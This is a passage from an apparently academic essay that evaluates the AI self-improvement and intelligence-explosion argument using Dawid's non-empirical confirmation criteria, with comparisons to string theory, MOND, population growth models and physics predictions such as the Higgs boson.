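4. More rivals never make the theory more likely to be viable.
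5. There are at least two possible numbers of rivals for which the smaller number makes viability strictly more likely, and also makes a failed search strictly more likely at some level of difficulty.

The proof compares the possible numbers of rivals in pairs, such as two and ten. With the smaller number, the theory is at least as likely to be viable and the search is at least as likely to fail. Within each pair, a failed search can therefore only shift probability towards the smaller number. No pair can lower the theory's probability, and the fifth assumption ensures that at least one pair raises it.

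If there are only two cases, few rivals and many, the calculation is short. Let v be the chance that the theory is viable in each case and f the chance that the search fails. Then:

rise in credence = P(few) × P(many) × (v_few − v_many) × (f_few − f_many) / P(failed search)

The rise is positive as long as both differences are positive. The theorem also allows for infinitely many rivals, provided the reader is not certain that there are infinitely many. A sceptic who accepts the assumptions but is unsure how many rivals exist must therefore accept that a failed search for them provides some support.

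### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a theory has few possible rivals. The theory has a 0.8 chance of being viable if rivals are few and a 0.1 chance if they are many. Before the search for rivals, the reader's credence that the theory is viable is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

If rivals are few, the search has a 0.9 chance of failing. If they are many, it has a 0.8 chance of failing on a hard problem and a 0.2 chance on an easy one. The reader considers hard and easy equally likely, so the average is 0.5. The overall chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

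| | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are few | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| The theory is viable | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| The problem is hard | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The failed search supports the theory, but it also supports the idea that the problem was too hard for the people working on it. In this example the second effect is larger. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and that it weakens the argument. They add that the comparison depends on how one measures support. Here the credence that the problem is hard rises by 17 percentage points and the credence that the theory is viable rises by 9, but the ratios of new to old credence are almost equal (1.34 and 1.31).

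Independent information about the problem's difficulty would help a lot. The same failure to find alternatives would raise credence in the theory to 0.56 if the reader knew the problem was easy, but only to 0.33 if the reader knew it was hard. Even an endless search that found no alternatives could not raise it above 0.8, the theory's chance of being viable when rivals are few.

### How much support does a failed search give?

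Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the rise in probability guaranteed by the theorem may be negligible, which would make the theorem useless for Dawid's larger purpose. On Menon's view, the rise becomes significant only if someone tunes the initial probabilities for the number of rivals implausibly. In the example, if a reader starts with a probability of 0.02 that rivals are few, instead of 0.3, the theory's probability rises only from 0.11 to 0.12.

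Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. In an earlier blog post about the theorem, Dawid and colleagues had said that the support might be tiny and that its strength depends heavily on context. Both sides therefore accept that the theorem alone settles little. They disagree about what a reasonable person should believe before the search for alternatives, and Dawid's answer relies on a separate argument from the field's record.

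The assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of rivals also looks doubtful. A process with many poorly measured parts leaves room for many theories and makes each of them hard to work out. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”*, proves a more general theorem that does not need this assumption. A failed search can therefore still support a theory, but the amount of support may change. If nine out of ten problems with many rivals were hard, the failed search in the example would raise the credence only to 0.34.

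A more basic objection concerns the assumption that extra rivals never make a theory more likely to be viable. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, asks why a theory's probability should depend on the number of its rivals at all, since scientists do not pick theories at random. He argues that defending this dependence requires either trusting the scientists' authority, which is itself non-empirical evidence, or giving equal credence to every possible theory, including those nobody has imagined. He concludes that the proof begs the question, because it can persuade only people who already accept non-empirical evidence.

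Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. In his example, ten theories each have a probability of 0.1, and a background hypothesis is true if any of the first five is correct. Eliminating the first theory lowers the probability of the background hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.44. He then lowers the probabilities of the other four theories that imply it, so they end up slightly below 0.1 even though they have one fewer rival. This seems to count the same evidence twice. The background hypothesis became less likely only because the first theory was eliminated, and the Bayesian update that raises each of the nine remaining theories to 0.11 already accounts for that elimination.

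His general complaint is stronger than his example. Dawid and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from several that fit the data, and often start with a wrong but fruitful one, such as Bohr's model of the atom. If so, scientists are more likely to find the right theory when fewer wrong ones are available. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about how scientists work, which the theorem assumes and does not prove.

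### Missing rivals and excluded rivals

Scientists may also disagree about whether a search for alternatives has failed. Rovelli argues that any theory, right or wrong, has no alternatives under suitable assumptions. String theorists have called their theory "the only game in town", and supporters of loop quantum gravity, a competing approach, say the same about theirs. Each group can exclude the other's theory by insisting on its own assumptions, and at least one set of assumptions may be false.

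In *No alternative to proliferation*, the quantum gravity researcher Oriti (2017) goes further and doubts that the premise is ever strictly true. Oriti observes that researchers on any open problem have several ideas at different stages of development. They can conclude that a theory has no alternatives by requiring features that only it has, or by dismissing the other theories as underdeveloped. Either way, they have already judged the theories by some other standard, and the no-alternatives argument only restates the result. If that standard was poor, the argument makes them more confident in the theory without giving them any further reason to accept it.

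A theory may also be underdeveloped because few people have worked on it. Oriti suggests that a fair comparison would account for the time, staff and money each theory has received. Dawid himself notes that a young physicist may join the most popular programme because it offers the best job prospects. When many do so, rivals can remain undeveloped for reasons unrelated to their merits. Oriti's remedy is a principle of proliferation, under which scientists should develop as many serious alternatives as they can, even to a theory that is doing well.

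Dawid does not see this as a reason to reject his approach. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), he argues that accepting the significance of such evidence gives scientists a reason to pursue alternative programmes and none to suppress them. The theorem fits this reply, because a failed search is informative only if it would probably have found a rival had there been many. But Oriti worries that, in practice, a research community that believes it has no alternatives may stop paying people to look for them.

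Oriti also finds it odd that a theory should become less credible as soon as someone proposes a rival, before anyone has assessed the rival. But if failing to find a rival raises the credence in a theory, finding one must lower it. In the worked example, finding a rival cuts the credence from 0.31 to about 0.16. It does seem wrong to count any passing suggestion as a rival, but requiring rivals to fit the existing data prevents some of this.

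The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford, whom Oriti quotes, gives another reason for caution from the history of science. He argues that scientists could repeatedly think of only one or a few theories that fit the evidence, and that later work routinely revealed others that fit it equally well. Mizrahi argues that philosophy has a similar problem with objections nobody has thought of yet. Both points apply to the argument for self-improvement because philosophers and mathematicians developed it long before economists estimated its parameters.

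### When a developed rival exists

In the dispute over modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), people try to use the no-alternatives argument even though a serious competitor is available. Stars far from the centre of a galaxy move about as fast as those closer in, although Newton's laws and the visible matter imply that they should be slower. Most cosmologists explain this by dark matter, which exerts gravity but is invisible. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed MOND as an alternative explanation, in which the law relating force and acceleration changes when accelerations are very small.

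MOND also predicts that a galaxy's ordinary mass is proportional to the fourth power of its outer rotation speed, and observations agree. Supporters of dark matter have approximately reproduced this relation in computer simulations, but those simulations have many adjustable settings.

De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reconstruct two arguments MOND's defenders use to try to disqualify dark matter. If either succeeded, MOND would have no rival. The first is that dark matter is unfalsifiable, because cosmologists can adjust its amount and distribution to fit each galaxy. The second is that a tuned simulation does not really explain the relation.

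Neither charge succeeds. Dark matter currently makes few firm predictions about single galaxies, but further work could change that, so it remains testable in principle. There is also no good reason to expect the correct theory to yield the relation directly from its basic equations, since complicated processes can produce regular patterns too. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid conclude that a requirement can exclude a rival only if scientists have strong reasons to think that a viable theory would satisfy it. This condition also answers part of Rovelli's objection, because scientists can use it to assess the assumptions behind a claim of no alternatives.

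They add that the current lack of an alternative explanation supports a theory only if scientists have searched so thoroughly that the lack suggests none exists. By this standard, cosmologists who favour dark matter have the better no-alternatives argument. Their case rests on specific failures of MOND, which does not successfully describe galaxy clusters and has had great difficulty with observations of the early universe.

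### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers gives the self-improvement argument a form that invites the same analysis. His version has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

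He qualifies each with "absent defeaters." He lets "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades, so his conclusion is much less specific about timing than the explosion claim.

Chalmers argues that people should be able to produce human-level intelligence faster than evolution did, because evolution worked without foresight. For the next step, he argues that developers can usually extend a method such as machine learning once it has worked. Copying a human brain would be an exception, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. The last step is essentially Good's argument and depends on the proportionality thesis.

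He then surveys the ways the conclusion could fail. There may be structural obstacles, such as a limit to intelligence or diminishing returns. Improving one ability repeatedly may not improve others, as when AI gets better at programming but no better at solving scientific or social problems. Or one of the defeaters may keep people and AI systems from using their ability to build more intelligent systems.

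Chalmers gives reasons to doubt most of these. For example, it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. He admits he has no conclusive argument against any kind of obstacle, and he asks opponents to say which one they rely on. Alongside its positive arguments, his case has the form of a no-alternatives argument. He lists the ways an explosion might fail to happen, finds none of them convincing enough, and concludes that the hypothesis deserves to be taken very seriously.

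The phrase "absent defeaters" also excludes some alternatives by definition. Chalmers is open about this, and a conditional conclusion can still be interesting. But the condition matters when someone uses his argument to set a credence about what will happen, because it excludes lack of motivation and active prevention, which he considers the most likely reasons for an explosion not to occur.

Chalmers's treatment of limited resources raises a similar problem. He says that a shortage could be classed either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there, and that the choice doesn't matter much for his purposes. But it matters a great deal for the acceleration claim. If a shortage of compute counts as a defeater, AI progress could stall for lack of compute and his conclusion would still be true. A supporter who uses the defeater clause to set such shortages aside has not shown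 that the compute account is wrong.

### Rival accounts of AI progress

At least three accounts of AI progress lead to something other than an explosion.

| Account | What happens once AI does most of the research |
|---|---|
| Research gets harder faster than AI improves | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| Compute limits progress | Progress speeds up until experiments become the bottleneck |
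| People and organisations set the pace | Human decisions and remaining human tasks hold back progress or its effects |

The first account is the growth model with r below 1. It is a developed rival to the acceleration claim, and uses the same equation and much of the same data. In 2010 Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answered that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 percent in the next generation. He also thought that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce some of the effects of an explosion. Those were reasonable guesses, but later estimates of r leave open whether it is above or below 1.

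The compute account is less settled, because measurements conflict on whether extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments. Its history illustrates Stanford's point. Chalmers's careful survey of obstacles in 2010 included limited resources, and he observed that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of something such as energy. He expected energy to suffice for many generations of AI, and thought something similar about money. He did not discuss the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas, which is now at the centre of the debate.

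On the third account, AI may keep improving quickly and may even automate much of AI research. But people and organisations take time to change how they work, and on this view their pace, more than AI's capability, determines how fast AI affects the world.

This account mainly concerns AI's effects, so it could be right even if software progress accelerated inside AI companies. It bears more directly on self-improvement if people still have to do part of the research. If AI does well on tasks with checkable answers but stays weak at open-ended ones, such as choosing what to investigate, the loop will move only as fast as people can do the open-ended tasks. Chalmers raised a similar possibility, that programming ability might improve without other abilities improving. But if much of AI research consists of tasks with checkable answers, the loop could run a long way before this weakness mattered.

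### Does the argument support any of the three claims?

All three accounts are compatible with the speed-up claim, which competes instead with the view that AI leaves the pace unchanged or lowers it. Researchers can test which view is right by comparing work done with and without AI, so they have little need to argue from the absence of alternatives. They still need to rule out other explanations for fast progress, since companies have also been adding compute and staff.

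The argument does not support the acceleration claim, which is the claim that most needs indirect support. Dawid and colleagues count theories that differ only in the value of a parameter as one theory, so an r of 1.2 and an r of 0.8 belong to the same theory. If the growth equation had no serious rival, that would support the equation but not any particular value of r, just as physicists' confidence in the Higgs mechanism did not extend to any particular version of it. If the two values were instead counted as separate theories, because one implies acceleration and the other a slowdown, the acceleration claim would have a developed rival, and its supporters would be in the same position as the defenders of MOND.

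They could escape that position by showing that a value of r below 1 conflicts with the data, as cosmologists argue that MOND conflicts with observations of galaxy clusters. Nobody has shown this. The central estimates slightly favour a value above 1 before any allowance for compute, and this should count as ordinary evidence about the parameter.

The explosion claim is in an even weaker position, because it faces all the rivals of the acceleration claim and also every account in which progress accelerates for a while but the acceleration ends too early to produce an explosion. Ord's minimum cycle time and Thorstad's bottlenecks are two such accounts. A critic of the explosion claim only has to show that acceleration might end after a few doublings.

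Sceptics cannot use the argument either. The explosion claim does not require a feedback loop that never levels off, so the fact that nobody has described one does not count against it.

### How hard has anyone searched?

For most of the argument's history, a failed search for alternatives would have meant little, because hardly anyone was searching. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that academics had largely neglected the idea, and that Good's article had been largely unappreciated when it appeared. Most of the discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small independent organisation. Exceptions included symposia that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised in 1999 and 2000.

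To represent this neglect in the worked example, suppose that so few people are looking that the search has a 0.85 chance of failing even when many rivals are possible, compared with 0.9 when few are. A failure then raises the credence only from 0.31 to 0.32, so decades without a well-developed rival would provide almost no evidence.

Chalmers's paper prompted a more organised discussion. In a reply, Chalmers acknowledged 26 contributions to a symposium on it, though only some engaged with the argument in detail and others took the subject in new directions. This is a small effort compared with the decades that physicists have spent on quantum gravity, where Oriti and Rovelli still reject the claim that there are no alternatives.

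Economists have since brought better tools to the problem, and their models include conditions under which self-improvement does not accelerate. This more serious search for alternatives counts somewhat against the acceleration claim because it found some, just as finding none would have counted in the claim's favor. The effect is probably modest, because diminishing returns were already on Chalmers's list, and a reader who had allowed for them learned less from seeing them in a model.

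Eliminating some rival accounts would now be more useful than finding new ones. Because r and the elasticity of substitution are so poorly known, anyone can construct an account that fits the data and predicts either outcome. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish would help exclude some of them.

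## The argument from explaining more than was intended

The self-improvement argument has developed rivals, so it gains little support from a failed search for alternatives. But a theory can gain support in another way, by solving problems it was not designed to solve. This is Dawid's argument from unexpected explanatory coherence.

### Counting theories and problems

Dawid defends this inference by comparing the number of possible theories with the number of problems in a field. If there are far more possible theories than problems, there is no particular reason to expect a theory built for one problem to solve another. If problems outnumber theories, each theory must on average solve several, and if only one theory is possible, it must solve them all. A theory that solves extra problems is therefore evidence that few theories are possible, which makes the theory we have more likely to be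 viable.

Suppose a field has eleven problems, and each has exactly one theory that solves it, picked at random from the possible theories. Someone builds a theory for one of the problems, which leaves ten.

| | 4 possible theories | 100 possible theories |
|---|---|---|
| Extra problems the theory solves, on average | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that it solves at least one | 0.94 | 0.10 |

In the earlier example of a failed search, the reader thought there was a 0.3 probability that rivals were few and had a credence of 0.31 in the theory. If the two columns stand for few rivals and many rivals, learning that the theory solves an extra problem raises that credence to about two thirds, while the failed search raised it only to 0.40.

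Most of this gain comes from the assumption that only one theory solves each problem. If nearly all of the hundred theories instead shared a principle that solves one of the extra problems, the 0.10 in the table would become 0.9. The same discovery would then raise the credence only from 0.31 to 0.32.

### How surprising was it?

Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, give a more general account of when a wide-ranging explanation should impress anyone. They consider unified theories, which cover several seemingly unrelated sets of data. Let u be the initial credence that the viable theory in some field is a unified one. Let s be the chance that a unified theory would fit the present data even if the viable theory were not unified. When scientists find a unified theory that fits, the credence that the viable theory is unified becomes:

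u / (u + (1 − u) × s)

If s is 1, scientists could always have found a unified theory, so finding one doesn't change the credence. In the paper's example, u is about 0.18, and if s is 0.1, finding a unified theory raises the credence to 0.69. Credence in the particular theory that scientists found is slightly lower, at 0.66, because there might be a second unified theory.

Usually s is a guess, but physicists have calculated it for grand unified theories, which treat three of the four fundamental forces as parts of one larger symmetry. Under plausible conditions, only about 3 percent of possible sets of particles would fit such a symmetry, and the known particles do. Someone who started with a credence of 0.03 in grand unification should raise it to 0.49. But the first theory of this kind led physicists to others that fit equally well, so any single version deserves less credence than that.

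Surprise can also come from ignorance, and Castellani and colleagues give that kind of surprise no weight. In one of their examples, some scholars tied the spread of the Indo-European languages to the expansion of farming from Anatolia, and others tied it to horse riding on the Eurasian steppe. Each account linked two major prehistoric changes, but the evidence constrained such accounts so weakly that a diligent scholar could expect to find one. Recent genetic studies have made both more doubtful. Conspiracy theories are an extreme case, where s is close to 1 because conspiracy theorists can connect almost anything.

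### String theory

Physicists developed string theory in the late 1960s to describe the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Its equations predicted a massless particle that did not fit nuclear physics. By 1974 a different theory was replacing string theory as the description of the strong force, and a few physicists had noticed that the particle had the properties of the graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity. String theory then became a candidate for a theory of all the forces.

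*String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (van Dongen, 2021) illustrates Dawid's argument with another success, which concerns the entropy of black holes. Entropy normally measures the number of microscopic arrangements a system could have. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, with a factor of one quarter in natural units. But nobody knew what the corresponding arrangements were. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the arrangements for certain idealised black holes and got the same factor.

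Nobody had designed string theory to give that result, and the calculation left no obvious room to adjust the answer. This is good evidence that the theory is consistent and fits with what physicists already believe about gravity and quantum mechanics. It is weaker evidence that the theory describes nature, because the agreement is between two calculations. Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy or observed the radiation that Hawking predicted, and the black holes in the calculation carry the maximum possible charge, unlike any that astronomers have seen.

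The appearance of gravity raises a different difficulty. It was a surprise when string theory was a theory of nuclei, but physicists have since worked on string theory largely because it includes gravity, so they can't count gravity as both the theory's purpose and an unexpected result.

Oriti adds that unexpected explanations count for something only after a theory has succeeded at its original task, a condition that bears on both examples. String theory lost to a competitor as a theory of the strong force, and it remains untested as a theory of quantum gravity. Oriti's condition may be too strict, since if a theory fails at one task and then does well at two others, its success still calls for some explanation. But the failed task should not be counted among the problems the theory has solved.

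In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid accepts that string theorists in the late 1990s were too optimistic about completing the theory and that conceptual progress has since slowed a lot, but he thinks the arguments for its viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. Rovelli calls such arguments valuable but too weak to make the theory reliable. The two disagree less than the tone of the dispute suggests, because Dawid doesn't claim that unexpected explanations are enough on their own. He thinks they also help by showing that physicists understand this difficult field well enough for its past successes to be relevant.

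### Reasons to believe and reasons to keep working

If a theory explains more than was intended, that might only show that it is worth pursuing, not that it should be accepted. Cabrera uses this distinction to analyse the dispute over string theory in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*.

In *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, Ruiz de Olano discusses a theory of the strong force that the physicist J. J. Sakurai proposed in 1960. Plenty of data existed, but Sakurai could not derive explicit quantitative predictions from the theory. He defended it mainly with an argument very close to Dawid's, that it unexpectedly helped with other problems. But he admitted that serious theoretical flaws kept it from being viable as it stood, and he wanted to persuade colleagues to develop it.

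Dawid holds that the strongest reason to work on a theory is a good chance that it is viable. That is often true, but it doesn't fit Sakurai, who recommended a theory that he knew was wrong in its existing form. His example also affects Dawid's use of history, because if physicists have often used unexpected explanations to choose what to work on, the later success of their field does not show that these explanations reliably indicated which theories were viable.

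### When rivals share the explanation

Dawid himself identifies the argument's main weakness, which is that the extra problems may have a deeper connection with the original one that has nothing to do with the particular theory. Oriti develops a version of this objection in which the success comes from a general principle that rival theories also contain. He credits Dawid with several other explanations of unexpected success that do not imply the theory is viable, but works through only this one.

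Black-hole entropy shows how this could happen. Loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, also gives an entropy proportional to area, although its supporters must set a free parameter to get the factor of one quarter. The physicist Steven Carlip has suggested that a symmetry near the horizon may determine the entropy regardless of the microscopic details. If he is right, many quantum theories of gravity would give the correct answer, and string theory would deserve little special credit for it.

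Oriti argues that physicists can find out whether a suspected principle accounts for a theory's unexpected explanations only by building theories that contain the principle but otherwise differ from the favoured one, and checking whether they explain the same things. Dawid would instead combine unexpected explanations with the argument that no alternatives have been found, while Oriti wants a deliberate effort to produce alternatives. Oriti seems right on this point, because physicists cannot tell how special an explanation is until they have seen what competing theories can explain.

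Historical cases are hard to use as evidence because people disagree about which theories showed unexpected coherence. In the master's thesis *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, Nowry (2024) cites Einstein's special relativity as a theory that succeeded without it. Castellani and colleagues use a slightly altered history of the same theory as a model case of surprising unification, because the theory joined mechanics and electromagnetism.

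Nowry also argues that Dawid's reasoning would have supported Henri Poincaré's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, just as strongly as it supports string theory. The example is weaker than it looks, because the mature aether theory of Poincaré and Hendrik Lorentz made the same predictions as special relativity, and Dawid counts theories with identical predictions as one. Still, van Dongen has reason to expect little from formal rules for choosing theories. He follows the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists weigh the virtues of theories much as people weigh moral values. The formula above shows what the argument depends on, but scientists still have to judge the value of s.

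### World population and output

A fact could support the self-improvement argument in this way if people built the argument without using it, the argument explains it, and no rival explains it equally well. Reports that AI speeds up research don't qualify because the argument predicts them, so they are ordinary evidence. The history of world population is a better candidate.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer set out to explain why the population grew faster and faster for most of history. In his model, each person has a small chance of finding a useful idea that everyone else can use, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Better technology supports a larger population, which grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size. If one doubling takes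 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250.

Kremer found roughly this pattern from prehistory until the second half of the twentieth century. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, the largest region, had the densest population and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, while the people on tiny Flinders Island had died out.

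This is very nearly the loop in the growth equation for AI research, with AI systems in place of people. I. J. Good did not use population history in 1965, so the pattern lies outside the original argument. The modern version of the argument is less independent of that history, because economists took its equation from the same family of idea-based growth models.

The argument does worse on the requirement that it explain the fact itself. Kremer's model explains the population figures, and the self-improvement argument borrows that model. World population would have had the same history whether or not AI research is going to accelerate. The figures are some evidence that growth can speed up when ideas lead to more producers of ideas. They don't show that AI research will speed up this way, because returns to research may have been high in ancient farming and may be low in modern software.

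The pattern is also compatible with rival views. Someone who thinks that r, the returns to research, is below 1 for AI software can accept everything Kremer wrote, so s in the formula above is close to 1. If a reader starts with a credence of 0.20 in the acceleration claim and sets s at 0.9, the fit with population history raises it only to 0.22. The differences between isolated regions also have a well-known competing explanation, since Jared Diamond attributes such differences largely to geography, including which plants and animals people could domesticate. With only five regions, it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effects of everything else that differed between them.

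The acceleration has also stopped. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population fell far behind the curve and was a little over eight billion in the mid-2020s. Its growth rate peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more people. Kremer's model allows for this. Supporters of the AI argument can reply that labs can copy AI systems as fast as hardware permits, which would restore the feedback. That may be so, but it is the claim in dispute, and the population figures cannot establish it.

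The data themselves are poor. Kremer had to rely on compilations of rough estimates, the oldest based on guesses about how many people a given area could feed. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that figures for early periods are too unreliable to establish a smooth acceleration. He thinks history may equally well consist of a few separate jumps in the growth rate, such as the ones that came with farming and industry. That matters for AI because growth that jumps from one steady rate to a higher one speeds up but does not keep accelerating.

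Estimates of world output add less evidence than they seem to. For most of history, researchers calculate them by multiplying estimated population by an assumed income not far above subsistence, so output accelerates almost automatically when population does. Recent output data are much better, but they don't show acceleration in the richest economies. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for well over a century, while the number of researchers has multiplied. Charles Jones developed his growth equation partly to explain that combination. One family of idea-based growth models can fit both the ancient acceleration and the modern steady growth, which counts in the theory's favour. But the models do this by using different exponents and different assumptions about births, and that flexibility lets them fit a wide range of histories.

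### Human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly asks how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He takes some evidence from human evolution. Over several million years, natural selection enlarged our ancestors' brains from about the size of a chimpanzee's to more than three times that size. If each further gain in intelligence had required exponentially more searching by natural selection, evolution should have slowed drastically. Yudkowsky sees no sign that it did, and infers that returns did not diminish sharply between chimpanzees and people.

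This evidence is only partly new to the argument. David Chalmers had already used evolution to argue that human-level machines are possible, though he did not use the growth of brains to estimate returns. More importantly, the claim that machines can improve themselves does not explain why human brains grew. Yudkowsky instead uses the fossil record to estimate something the argument needs. This is reasonable, but it does not show that the argument has unexpected coherence. The record is better treated as ordinary, indirect evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind.

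Even as ordinary evidence, it has gaps. Brains did not redesign brains, so the process lacked the feedback that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Selection also favours traits that leave more surviving children, so competition to outwit neighbours could have kept brains growing even if each increase added less general ability than the last.

Another rival explanation is that culture deserves most of the credit. On this view, larger brains were useful because they let people learn more from one another, and human power grew as knowledge accumulated. Brains have not grown much in the past 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to spacecraft in that time. The fossil record fits two interpretations. A supporter of the self-improvement argument could say that the right kind of brain made all of this possible, and a critic could say that accumulating the knowledge took a very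 long time and a great many people.

A closer test would use AI research itself. If researchers fitted the growth model to one kind of software and it then correctly described several others without refitting, the model would have explained more than they built it to explain. So far, estimates of r differ so much between kinds of software that the right value for one can imply the wrong answer about acceleration in another.

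## Physics predictions trusted before the test and then confirmed

The self-improvement argument gets little support from the search for rivals or from unexpected explanations. However, physicists have correctly trusted some predictions for years before anyone could test them, including the Higgs mechanism, gravitational waves, the nuclear chain reaction, and the prediction that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Because all four succeeded, they can't show how often such trust is justified, but a reader can compare what physicists knew before each test with what researchers know about AI.

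### The Higgs mechanism

The standard model of particle physics describes the known elementary particles and three of the four forces between them. Its equations have gauge symmetry, which means that they keep the same form when certain quantities change by different amounts at different places and times. Physicists need this symmetry to get usable predictions. But the obvious way to give a particle mass is to add a mass term to the equations, and for particles such as the electron that term breaks the symmetry. The theory therefore seemed to require these particles to have no mass, but experiments showed that they did.

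In 1964 several physicists, including Peter Higgs, independently published a solution. They proposed a field that fills all of space and has its lowest energy at a nonzero value. The field settles at that value, and particles that interact with it behave as if they had mass. The equations keep their symmetry because they contain no explicit mass terms for these particles. The photon stays massless, as it should. The proposal also implied at least one new particle, the Higgs boson.

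Wolf sets out Dawid's account of why physicists believed this before they had found the particle:

1. Only quantum field theory could describe fast particles at atomic and smaller scales.
2. Calculating how particles interact required a renormalizable theory, in which physicists can deal with the infinities that otherwise spoil the results.
3. Renormalizable theories of the necessary kind have gauge symmetry.
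4. A theory with gauge symmetry and massive particles needs the Higgs mechanism.

Experiments had strongly supported the first three steps, and physicists had measured the particle masses. The standard model gets those masses wrong without the Higgs mechanism, even though the mechanism can be discussed separately from the rest of the model. The existing data therefore required something like it.

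The Higgs mechanism did well on all three of Dawid's criteria. In *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, a Stockholm University profile of his work, Dawid explains that physicists had been quite sure of some kind of Higgs boson since the 1980s, when experiments had confirmed the standard model well. No other satisfactory explanation of particle masses was in sight, and the field had a good record of predictions. The wider theory, though not the mechanism itself, also showed some unexpected coherence. Physicists had adopted gauge symmetry to make their calculations work, and it turned out to provide a framework for classifying all the elementary particles.

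Physicists strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that cost billions of dollars, to find some kind of Higgs boson, but as Dawid and colleagues describe, they had no particular trust in any specific model. There might be one Higgs field or several, and the new particle might be elementary or made of smaller parts. Its mass was also unknown. The collider's scientists announced the discovery in 2012, 48 years after the proposal.

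The Higgs mechanism could be right whether the particle turned out to be light or heavy, but the acceleration claim depends on the value of r, the returns to research, and is false if r is 0.8.

### Gravitational waves

According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, masses curve space and time. If the masses move in certain ways, the changes in curvature should spread outwards as waves. Physicists took about forty years to agree that the theory predicts these waves, although the prediction looks straightforward today.

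Einstein at first doubted that gravitational waves could exist. The simplest source of radio waves is a changing electric dipole, such as a charge moving back and forth, and gravity has no equivalent. Einstein later derived three types of wave, and Arthur Eddington showed that two of them were products of the choice of coordinates, like a bend in the grid lines of a map. Eddington also doubted the third. Einstein and Nathan Rosen then concluded that gravitational waves did not exist, but Einstein changed his mind after discussions with colleagues.

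Wolf credits Felix Pirani and Richard Feynman with the more convincing arguments, around the time of a 1957 conference at Chapel Hill, that led people to start searching for gravitational waves. Feynman imagined beads that slide along a stick with some friction. A passing wave would move the beads and the friction would warm the stick, so the wave must carry energy. In 1972 the physicists William Press and Kip Thorne wrote that general relativity predicts the waves "unequivocally", and they regretted the decades of doubt.

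Attempts to detect gravitational waves failed for the first two decades. Meanwhile, in 1974, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a star that sends out regular radio pulses, in orbit around another star. Several years of timing the pulses showed that the orbit was shrinking, as it should if the pair was losing energy to gravitational waves. This was strong indirect evidence that the waves exist. In September 2015, the LIGO observatory's two detectors recorded waves from a pair of merging black holes, about a century after Einstein first worked on them.

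Of Dawid's criteria, past success gave the most support to the prediction of gravitational waves. General relativity had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and in 1919 astronomers had confirmed its prediction that the Sun bends starlight. Dawid designed this criterion, the meta-inductive argument, for cases where other theories have succeeded. Wolf extends it to new uses of the same theory, because applying a theory far outside its tested range carries a similar risk. A search for rival theories mattered less, since gravitational waves followed from a theory that physicists already accepted.

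Cosmologists took that risk on a much larger scale when they applied general relativity, which had been tested on Earth and in the solar system, to the whole universe, at distances more than 15 orders of magnitude greater. In 1930 Eddington showed that Einstein's model of an unchanging universe was unstable, so a slight disturbance would make it expand or contract. Einstein wrote the next year that this instability was reason enough to abandon the model, even without Edwin Hubble's observations of receding galaxies. Those observations could still be explained in other ways, and Eddington thought the instability strengthened the case that the universe was really expanding.

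Extrapolating the growth model of AI research over many doublings is different from applying general relativity beyond the solar system. General relativity has the same equations and constants among the galaxies as in the solar system, while the exponents in the growth model vary between kinds of software. The doubts also differ. Physicists trusted general relativity but disagreed about whether it implied gravitational waves, while doubts about the growth model concern the value of r. Anyone can check that acceleration follows if r is above 1.

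### The nuclear chain reaction

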